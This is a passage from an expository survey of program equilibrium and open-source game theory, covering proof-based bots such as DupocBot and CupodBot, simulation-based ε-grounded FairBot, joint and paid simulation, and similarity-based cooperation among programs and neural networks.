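Let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" and let f(k) = k, which grows fast enough. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, the search finds it and the program cooperates. The proof system can prove this from the code, so the theorem applies, and two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate for every k above k₂.

A large limit k is enough because the proof grows much more slowly than the limit. The proof has to include k, but writing a trillion takes only 13 digits, while a limit of a trillion allows a trillion characters. The theorem shows that the threshold k₂ exists but doesn't give its value. If k is too small for any proof of cooperation to fit, both copies defect.

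Because its proof system is sound, DupocBot(k) cannot be exploited at any k, even one too small for it to cooperate with itself. For the same reason, two DupocBots that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium. A player facing DupocBot gets 2 if DupocBot cooperates, because the player's own program must then cooperate too, and at most 1 if DupocBot defects.

The two programs can also have different limits and different code. Critch calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever a proof that its opponent cooperates exists within its search limit. The function G makes this limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. He proves that any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other if G grows fast enough and both programs' limits are large enough.

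### When the lenient program does worse

Critch and colleagues compare DupocBot with its apparent opposite, CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds such a proof and defects.

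For large k, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot seems friendlier than DupocBot. The argument is the same as for DupocBot with the actions exchanged. A short enough proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Critch's theorem they do. Critch and colleagues conclude that if two institutions cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, becoming transparent could end their cooperation. They advise such institutions to adopt a rule like DupocBot's, which cooperates on positive evidence that the other will cooperate, before revealing their inner workings.

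A third program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it proves that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". For large k, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with another CIMCIC, even though two CIMCICs might seem bound to wait for each other in a standoff.

Critch and colleagues end up with ten open problems. Besides the search for a more direct proof of Löb's theorem, they ask for:

- the outcomes of three matches: DupocBot against CupodBot, CupodBot against CIMCIC, and DupocBot against DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects"
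- a PrudentBot with a length limit, and a program for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third, still more harmful action, which would aim for mutual cooperation first and mutual defection second
- a bounded theory that tracks the length of every proof, and software that uses it to calculate the limit each program needs
- a working DupocBot that cooperates with itself on an ordinary computer
- conditions under which a population that contains DupocBots evolves to reward cooperation that others can easily verify

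### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs are mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates while its opponent defects. But Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker, so one program's proof search might succeed where its mirror image fails.

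Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by building a proof system, S, that treats the two actions alike. S consists of Peano Arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. A proof's length is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging the two action symbols throughout a proof in S, which Duclaux and colleagues call transposition, produces another valid proof of the same length.

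DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", and CupodBot searches for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". Transposition swaps both the programs and the actions, so it turns the first sentence into the second. With the same limit k, therefore, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates, which cannot happen in a sound proof system. So both searches fail for every k, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and their payoffs are 3 and 0 respectively. Both sentences are true, but neither has a proof within the limit.

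Duclaux and colleagues also correct Critch and colleagues' claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. For any given opponent, DIMCID defects once k is large enough. The condition it tries to prove is "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this one can be true regardless of what would happen if DIMCID did cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore prove the condition and make DIMCID defect. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect for large k. This also settles DupocBot's match against DIMCID, in which both defect for large k.

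### Failed searches and the choice of proof system

CupodBot's match against CIMCIC and the bounded PrudentBot both raise the harder question of how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. Such a proof can't always fit within the limit of the failed search. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If a proof of the search's failure fit within the same limit, that proof would show that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

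Duclaux and colleagues connect the remaining cases to an open question in logic. For each n, S can prove that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Such a proof needs at least nᵋ symbols for some ε > 0, but nobody seems to know whether about n symbols are enough. A bounded PrudentBot exists and, for large k, exploits CooperateBot. It cooperates with itself and with DupocBot only if it can prove within its limit that they defect against DefectBot, and showing that it can would answer the open question. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. The obvious bounded counterpart to using PA+1 is to give PrudentBot's second search a larger limit, but Duclaux and colleagues report outcomes only for a single shared limit.

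The results therefore depend on the proof system to different degrees:

| Match | Outcome | Limit k | What the result requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and DefectBot | Both defect | Every k | Soundness |
| DupocBot and DupocBot | Both cooperate | Large k | Bounded Löb's theorem |
| CupodBot and CupodBot | Both defect | Large k | Bounded Löb's theorem |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates | Every k | Soundness, and exact symmetry between the actions |
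| DupocBot and DIMCID | Both defect | Large k | Soundness and bounded Löb's theorem |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | Unknown | Large k | An answer about the length of proofs that a search fails |

Many proof systems are sound, but the bounded theorem also needs a system that can express every computable function and write numbers compactly. Critch and colleagues further assume that the system can verify a proof in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. For S, Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. The transposition result is the most sensitive to the choice of system. If a system fixes "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, exchanging the symbols can turn an axiom into a falsehood. The proof then no longer works, though the conjecture may still be true for that system.

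Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. It settles 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs and leaves the other nine conditional on unresolved questions about proof length. Because the kernel checks every proof, the proofs' validity doesn't depend on who wrote them. But the kernel cannot check whether the definitions describe the intended programs, so Duclaux and colleagues isolate ten definitions that a sceptical reader has to inspect.

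### Opponents about which little is provable

DupocBot can be impractical to run even though the theorem about it is machine-checked, because searching all texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If both programs begin with the known proof that they cooperate, they can finish in a fraction of a second. This works best when the programs follow a common standard, since they have to search more when their designs can vary more.

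Opaque opponents are a more serious difficulty, because DupocBot cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will. It defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to verify, just as it does against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards others for being easy to analyse. But designers can't simply tidy up a large neural network, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training and there is no short specification from which to derive it.

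The objection is weaker for a single decision. A network with fixed weights, a fixed input and no randomness performs a finite calculation, and a complete record of that calculation is a proof of its output. So if such a network reads DupocBot's code and outputs "cooperate", a proof of its cooperation exists. The proof may be far too long for a blind search to find, and the sensible way to obtain it would be to run the network. A general guarantee, such as a proof that the network cooperates whenever its opponent provably does, remains out of reach. Two FairBots can get this guarantee from a line of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal workings of networks will help, but acknowledge that much remains to be done.

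Replacing proof with strong evidence would make the approach more widely usable but less secure. Critch and colleagues argue that their results don't depend on the rigidity of logic, and they offer a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least ½, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95. But this program still requires a proof, even though the statement it proves is about probability. If a program acts on a confident guess instead, no soundness theorem guarantees that the guess is right, and an opponent that can make itself look cooperative can exploit it.

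Principals who delegate can instead place the network inside a short program that alone determines the action and uses the network only to suggest proofs, which the program checks. The opponent can then ignore the network's weights and analyse the short program, provided that the program always checks the standard proof of cooperation, whatever the network suggests. This does not help a predicted agent whose entire decision procedure is the network, because the opponent has no simpler program to analyse.

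## Programs that simulate each other

A program can run its opponent even if it cannot analyse it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the obvious rule is to simulate how the opponent would act against this program and do the same. This works against programs that always cooperate or always defect. But if both programs follow this rule, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses a move.

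Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repairs the rule with one extra line:

> With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its action.

When two copies of this program, ε-grounded FairBot, play each other, each run either cooperates outright, with probability ε, or starts another run. The probability that the chain is still growing after k runs is (1 − ε)ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k increases, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies the action of the run it started, so both players' programs cooperate. If the extra line read "defect" instead, the same copying would make both defect.

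### What an opponent can gain

Suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability q against ε-grounded FairBot. It also cooperates with probability q when FairBot simulates it, because it receives the same input both times and can't tell which run counts. FairBot therefore cooperates with probability

p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other player cooperates, whatever else happens. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

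1 + 2p − q = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below ½, this payoff rises with q, so the opponent does best to cooperate every time and get 2. Another copy of FairBot does that, so two copies form a program equilibrium. If ε is above ½, FairBot cooperates so often whatever its opponent does that the opponent gets more by defecting. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Oesterheld's 2022 note, where each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 4, it is ⅔.

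FairBot punishes opponents in proportion to how often they defect. With ε = 0.01, if an opponent cooperates 95% of the time, FairBot also cooperates about 95% of the time, and the opponent gets 1.95 instead of 2. CliqueBot would defect against the same opponent because it isn't a copy of CliqueBot. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld said it is unclear how much a player should suffer for defecting 5% more often. He added that researchers usually leave robustness as an intuitive notion. Here it means that changes to an opponent's text make no difference unless they change how the opponent acts.

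A smaller ε protects FairBot better but makes it run longer. DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε against FairBot, and FairBot gets 1 − ε. These are 1.02 and 0.99 when ε is 0.01, but 1.8 and 0.6 when ε is 0.4. So FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike its proof-based namesake. When two copies meet, each player's chain averages 1/ε runs, counting the first, or 100 runs when ε is 0.01 and 2.5 when ε is 0.4. The length varies a lot, and when ε is 0.01, about one chain in twenty exceeds 300 runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times among the program's weaknesses. Long run times matter most when there is a time limit, as in a tournament of such programs that Filan entered, which disqualified any that ran for too long.

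In return, FairBot does not have to analyze how its opponent works, so it can play against a large neural network as easily as a three-line script. Its code guarantees that it cooperates if DupocBot does, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore relaxes the test to require defection with probability at least θ, and the two programs cooperate as long as θ is no more than 1 − ε. Like the proof-based FairBot, the simulating one cooperates with CooperateBot.

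### A repeated game in a single round

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the tit for tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld points out that ε-grounded FairBot does the same thing in a chain of simulations. The deepest run corresponds to the first round, each run above it to the next round, and the run that determines the real action to the last round. Nothing in a run indicates whether another run is simulating it, just as players in a repeated game may not know whether there will be another round.

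This gives a general way to turn a strategy for a repeated two-player game into a program for the one-shot game. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and plays the strategy's response to the resulting move. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy, so a strategy that gets an opponent to cooperate over many rounds can do the same in a single round.

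The recipe works only for strategies that react to the opponent's last move. A program runs one simulation of its opponent and receives one action. The simulated opponent may have run a simulation of its own, but the program doesn't receive that result. It therefore has no record of earlier moves and can't follow a rule such as "punish whoever defected first".

Cooper and colleagues show why the program can't simply run more simulations. If each run starts more than one simulation on average, the simulations multiply faster than they finish, and the programs can fail to halt. For example, if each run starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, the average is 2(1 − ε), which is more than one whenever ε is below ½. With ε = 0.01, the probability that the process ever halts is only about 1%.

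### A third player

With three players, each program can feasibly simulate only one of the other two, but that is sometimes enough. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where a cooperator gives every player 1 and a defector keeps 2 for itself, each program can pick one of the others at random and copy its action. Cooper and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium for ε up to ⅓. The programs don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting punishes all the other players.

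Cooper and colleagues then construct a game in which a punisher does need to know. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can leave these payoffs alone, or take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, or do the reverse. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. The payoffs when player 2 defects depend on who responds:

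| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 takes 3 from player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 defects too | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both responses together | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Player 2's payoff falls below 6 only if both responses occur, so player 3 has to defect whenever it sees player 2 defect. But then if player 1 simulates player 3 and sees a defection, player 3 may have started it or may be punishing player 2 for defecting in a deeper simulation. Player 1 can't tell from the defection alone which player to fine, and fining the wrong one rewards the player that defected first.

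Simulating one player more often than the other doesn't help. If player 1 fines whichever player it sees defect, it can deter player 2 only if its probability of simulating player 2 exceeds its probability of simulating player 3 by at least ⅔. Deterring player 3 requires an equally large difference in the other direction, so player 1 can't deter both. Fining the player it did not see defect fails for similar reasons, so the original construction can't sustain full cooperation in this game.

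### Shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting each program settle how many earlier rounds there have been before it simulates anyone. In the first version of their program, all players' programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program then does the following:

1. It counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
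2. If T is 0, it plays its strategy's opening move.
3. Otherwise, it reconstructs T earlier rounds. For each one it runs every player's program, including its own, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, so that those programs arrive at a smaller count.
4. It applies its strategy to the complete list of simulated moves.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the third, so T, the number of earlier rounds, is 2. The program first runs every player's program on the sequence starting at 0.04, where T is 0 and they make their opening moves. It then runs them all on the sequence starting at 0.35, where T is 1 and they respond to that first round. Finally, it chooses its own action given the results of both rounds. Every simulated program has a smaller T than the program that runs it, so the process must end. No program can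 detect whether others are simulating it from a later round.

Programs also have private random numbers, which they could use to hide a plan to defect. If a simulated program uses these numbers, the simulator records a special mark instead of the program's action, and its strategy can punish in response.

The folk theorem for these programs holds for any number of players. If the players can reach a list of payoffs with correlated strategies, and each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff, then those payoffs are achieved by a program equilibrium in which all the programs share some small ε. The programs can also use their shared sequence as the coin toss that Tennenholtz's programs lack.

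The programs halt with probability 1. But if at least two of them use an ε below ½, their expected running time is infinite, because the number of simulations multiplies at each level. Most of these simulations are duplicates, since a game with n players has only n different runs in each round. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

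### Private randomness

Programs on different people's computers may not share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues therefore study the same algorithm when each program has its own random sequence, which it feeds to the programs it simulates.

Full cooperation in the game with fines can still be sustained after this change. Player 1 fines whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once anybody has defected. If player 2 defects with probability q, it gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so defecting lowers its expected payoff when ε is below ⅙. More generally, whenever each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, programs with private randomness can sustain any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff.

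Access to the whole history also helps in two-player games. Suppose an agreement lets player 2 make a greedy move at random half the time. A program that has only the last move can't determine whether a greedy move belongs to the permitted half. But if the players replace the randomness with a fixed pattern of moves over the simulated rounds, a program with the full record can check each move against the pattern.

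The method fails when punishers have to act together, as Cooper and colleagues show with three pirates who have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects against two cooperators gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. Two pirates who hire lawyers can enforce a split of 9 each, whatever the third does, but a pirate who is alone in hiring one can't restrain a defector. Programs with shared randomness can sustain 10 each because no pirate's minimax payoff is above 9.

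With private randomness, pirate 1 can get more than 10. Its program looks at the random number just after the one that ended its count, and defects if that number is below ¾. A pirate who simulates this program removes only earlier numbers from the sequence, so it sees pirate 1 defect either in every simulated round or in none. Each of the other two therefore detects the plan with probability ¾ at most, independently of each other and of what pirate 1 really does. If both respond to a detection by hiring a lawyer, they do so together with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise, pirate 1 gets 13 on average. Its expected payoff is

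(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10¾.

Punishing by defection instead leaves pirate 1 with about 10.66, which is still more than 10.

Other simulating programs can sometimes do better. In one of Cooper and colleagues' trust games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated move is fair. If player 2 is greedy with probability g, its expected payoff is (1 − g)(2 + 4g), which reaches $2.25 at g = ¼, while a player who is always fair gets $2. But if player 1 runs the program twice with independent random numbers and requires a fair move both times, player 2's expected payoff is (1 − g)²(2 + 4g), which is highest at g = 0. Player 2 therefore submits a program that is always fair. That program never simulates anyone,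 so running it twice can't start an endless chain of simulations.

No such refinement solves the pirates' problem. Cooper and colleagues prove this for every program that uses the other programs only by running them, whether against the submitted programs or against others of the same kind. The theorem excludes programs that could punish an opponent by deliberately running forever. Each remaining program can be assigned a random time step, which is the depth of the simulations it starts. If a program defects only from some step onwards, the others can detect this only from the next step.

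Let t be the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least ¾, and suppose pirate 1 defects from t onwards. Punishment can deter this only if pirate 2 reaches step t + 1 with probability at least ¾. But then pirate 2 could defect from t + 1 onwards, and deterring that requires pirate 1 to reach t + 2 with probability at least ¾, which contradicts the choice of t. So without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve every payoff that the folk theorem allows. Which payoffs it can achieve is still an open question.

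### Watching a simulation together

Players can also use a device that runs the simulation for all of them. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with a device that obtains both agents' code, simulates a single round and shows both agents the result. This does not help the agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents who have watched a simulation know that they are real, so they defect even if the simulated agents cooperated.

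The simulated agents therefore also have a simulation device, as do the agents they simulate, and so on. Each device has some probability, say 1%, of not running a simulation, which stops the recursion. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs, but no agent can tell whether it is real. Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in any simulation below it. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that a device runs a simulation. If the agent defects and is real, it gets 3. If it defects and is simulated, every pair above it defects and the real agents get 1 each. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p, while cooperating gives 2, so cooperating is at least as good when p is ½ or more. At p = 0.99, defecting gives 1.02, the same as DefectBot gets against ε-grounded FairBot at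 ε = 0.01.

Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities to where it is, but most methods give the same answer here, because an agent about to act knows how many simulations have run below it, and each number occurs at most once in the hierarchy. The probability that it is n levels below reality is then pⁿ(1 − p).

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this set-up is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts p times as much as the one before. If p is large enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff are therefore possible in equilibrium, for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness as roughly a version of this device that works without a central operator.

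The equivalence also means that simulating programs share the weaknesses of repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if everyone knows that the device can run at most 50 simulations, agents who see 50 know they are real and defect. Agents who see 49 know that any pair above them will defect, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at every lower number. A computing budget therefore has to be uncertain as well as large. Unfair equilibria are also possible, such as one in which an agent demands that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

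Kovařík and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because an agent's owner has to agree to its use and would refuse if they expected to lose by it. By that argument, no player should do worse than without the device, but one player could still take nearly all the gain.

The harder practical question is whether agents can tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues describe two donors who each authorise a third party to give up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each donor submits a program that takes a list of simulated donations and returns a real donation. The programs see only that list, so they can't tell whether they are being simulated. If they instead paid by logging in to their owners' bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks to simulate the programs without their noticing.

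### Paying to simulate

All these arrangements let every player learn about the others, and they treat simulation as free or at least affordable. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, let only one player simulate, and charge for it. Their main example is Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

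| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble has its assistant defect with high probability in every equilibrium, so Alice walks out. If Alice can pay $7,000 for a simulation that reveals the assistant's action, and the assistant can't react to being simulated, there is a new equilibrium. Alice simulates with probability ⅚ and trusts blindly with probability ⅙, while the assistant defects with probability 7%. Bobble expects $25,000 whichever action it chooses, because defecting earns it $150,000 only when Alice trusts blindly, and $150,000 × ⅙ = $25,000. Alice is indifferent between simulating and trusting blindly, because simulating saves her $100,000 × 0.07 = $7,000 on average, which is what it costs. She expects $16,250 either way.

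When the price of simulation falls, Bobble defects less often. At a price of c thousand dollars, it defects with probability c/100. Alice simulates just as often as before, because her probabilities have to keep Bobble indifferent and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on the price. Above $20,000, simulating is too expensive to support this equilibrium. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out also exists at any price above zero.

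Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games in which lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. Suppose this player could openly commit to an action first. If every outcome it would then choose is better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't qualify, because the model assumes that a simulator makes its best response to what it learns, and the best response to cooperation is to defect. ε-grounded FairBot can reward cooperation because its code makes it copy the simulated player's action.

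The result for trust games also depends on the simulation revealing exactly what the assistant will do, including the outcome of any random draw. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues study a simulator that learns only the probabilities. Alice would trust any assistant that defects less than 20% of the time, so Bobble would choose one that defects almost that often. Trusting it would earn her almost nothing, so she would have no reason to pay for the simulation.

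In other games, the option to simulate can hurt either player or both. It benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It hurts both when cooperation depends on a secret. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, two partners could start a successful company, with one of them protecting the profits with a four-letter password. The other will steal the money if it can cheaply simulate the choice of password, so the first partner refuses to join the company. In some games, both players gain only when simulation has an intermediate price, because free simulation would be unfair to one player and prohibitively expensive simulation would be unfair to the other.

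Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it, at no cost and by choice. Consider this game from the same paper, with the simulator choosing the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whichever row the simulator chooses, so it plays Left, and the simulator plays Down and gets 2. But if the simulator will observe the column player's move before choosing its own, the column player can choose Right. The simulator's best response is then Up, which gives it 1 and the column player 2.

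The ten-dollar game works the same way. If the simulator always simulates the other player before making its own demand, the other player can demand nine dollars, and the simulator's best response is to demand one. Their demands then never total more than ten dollars, so they avoid both getting nothing, but the player who can see the other's decision gets the smaller share.

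## Cooperation when the other's procedure is only partly visible

Every program described so far receives its opponent's complete code, even if it only compares that code with its own or runs it. Players rarely know that much about each other. A company may know only that a rival uses software from the same supplier, and a customer may be able to test a program without reading it. Their uncertainty is about how the other side decides, rather than about facts such as its strength. Reading complete code is also awkward for neural networks. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* points out, if two networks read each other's weights, at least one needs an input as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs.

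### A single number for similarity

That paper studies policies that observe only one number, which measures how different the two players' policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might learn that their policies came from the same code base. The simplest such policy cooperates if the number is at most a threshold θ and defects otherwise.

Two such policies differ only in their thresholds, so a natural measure is the gap between the thresholds plus some noise. Player i observes

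dᵢ = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 1 − x, with x no more than ½. The gap is now x. Player 2 still cooperates if x + Z₂ ≤ 1, which has probability 1 − x. Player 1 cooperates if x + Z₁ ≤ 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x. Player 1's cooperation therefore falls twice as fast as player 2's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating costs a player 1 and the other's cooperation is worth 2, so player 1 expects

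1 + 2(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2,

which is what it had before. An even lower threshold makes it worse off. So does a higher one, because that widens the gap and makes player 2 defect more often, while player 1 still always cooperates. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium, but only just. Cooperation survives in this game if the other player's cooperation falls at least half as fast as one's own, and here it falls exactly half as fast. If mutual cooperation paid 3 and lone defection 4, any deviation would lose. If they paid 1.5 and 2.5, lowering the threshold would pay.

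Any other common threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. With thresholds of 0.3, for example, each player cooperates 30% of the time. If both players submit thresholds of zero or less, they always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

The scale of the noise makes no difference by itself, because if the noise is ten times larger, the players can multiply their thresholds by ten and act exactly as before. But its shape matters. If the noise has no upper limit, no finite threshold guarantees cooperation, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. With normally distributed noise and the payoffs above, the equilibria are the common thresholds at or below the peak of the distribution, so each player cooperates at most half the time.

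A more serious problem is that players may be able to fake similarity. Suppose a player who always defects can make the number zero with probability q. Against a threshold of 1, its expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is more than 2 if q is above ½. Wärneryd's objection about defectors with green beards is the case where q is 1.

### What one bit can do

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives a folk theorem for what players can achieve with the best possible measure of difference. An outcome is an equilibrium under some measure if the players can reach it by randomising independently and it gives each of them at least its minimax payoff. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part of the agreement when it observes 0 and punishes when it observes 1.

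One bit can thus replace the whole source code used in Tennenholtz's theorem. But a mediator, instead of the players, then has to inspect the policies. To compute the bit, the mediator must be able to recognise the agreed policies and know which agreement the players want.

Measures that track similarity in a more ordinary sense support fewer outcomes. The folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates while player 2 defects a third of the time, but the measure that supports it treats two copies of player 1's policy as more different than the two unequal policies. A second theorem excludes such measures. It requires that:

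- the game is symmetric, and each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions
- the measure treats both players alike and never tends to rate different policies as closer than exact copies
- a player can always play whatever it likes while looking as different from the other as possible.

Under these conditions, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-improves on. If their payoffs differed, the player with the lower payoff could do better by copying the other's policy. This result would make choosing among equilibria much easier, but the first condition excludes the ten-dollar game. In that game, each player's payoff depends on whether the two demands are compatible, so it is not a sum of separate contributions from each demand.

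### Learning to cooperate with similar policies

An equilibrium is little help to learning agents if they never find it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports experiments with neural networks in a harder version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action is a mathematical function. A network cooperates more the closer its function is to one target, and defects more the closer it is to another. Each player's payoff is −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under full mutual defection. The networks observe a noisy measure of how differently they behave and take turns adjusting their weights towards a best response to each other.

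Starting from random weights, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In all 26 runs at least one player got less than −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. They defected because a policy of cooperating only with similar policies helps a player only if the opponent already has such a policy. Against any other opponent, defection is a best response, so neither network gains by adopting the policy first.

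A second set of networks first learned to do well against exact copies of themselves and against randomly generated networks, in a training stage called "cooperate against copies and defect against random". When these networks then trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as the theorem about equal payoffs would suggest.

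The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but then quickly unlearned part of that cooperation. Pretraining against random networks also prepares a network poorly for a trained opponent that defects, and a network that has only learned to tell copies from random networks may cooperate with opponents that are not similar enough to it.

### Beliefs about the other program

A similarity score is one kind of partial information. Duclaux and colleagues allow any kind by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a probability distribution over a finite list of programs, and a function called a transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, the result is the ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent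 submits, the programs get no information about each other, and the players are in effect choosing actions in the base game.

Programs need a rule for acting on uncertain beliefs. Duclaux and colleagues have each program add up the probabilities of the candidate opponents it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, which they call its caution. Suppose a version of DupocBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, assigns probability 0.6 to facing DupocBot and 0.4 to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution is 0.6 or less. But it then loses DupocBot's protection against exploitation, because its opponent may be DefectBot.

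In this framework, partial information is useless if both players can change their actions without being detected. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, it could substitute a program that looks the same to the other player and takes that action given that belief. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which each player submits a single program with certainty, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.

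To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium and play actions a₁ and a₂. Player 1 could switch to a program that looks the same to player 2's program but plays a best response to a₂. Player 2's program would receive the same belief and still play a₂. In equilibrium this switch cannot benefit player 1, so a₁ must already be a best response to a₂. The same argument applies to player 2. Conversely, programs that unconditionally play a Nash equilibrium of the base game remain in equilibrium under any transparency map.

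In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate undetected, because that player must be making a best response and so defects, and the other then does better to defect too. In the ten-dollar game, the theorem rules out the wasteful agreements that programs could enforce by reading each other's code, such as one dollar each. The only outcomes left are the eleven efficient splits and the one where both players demand ten dollars.

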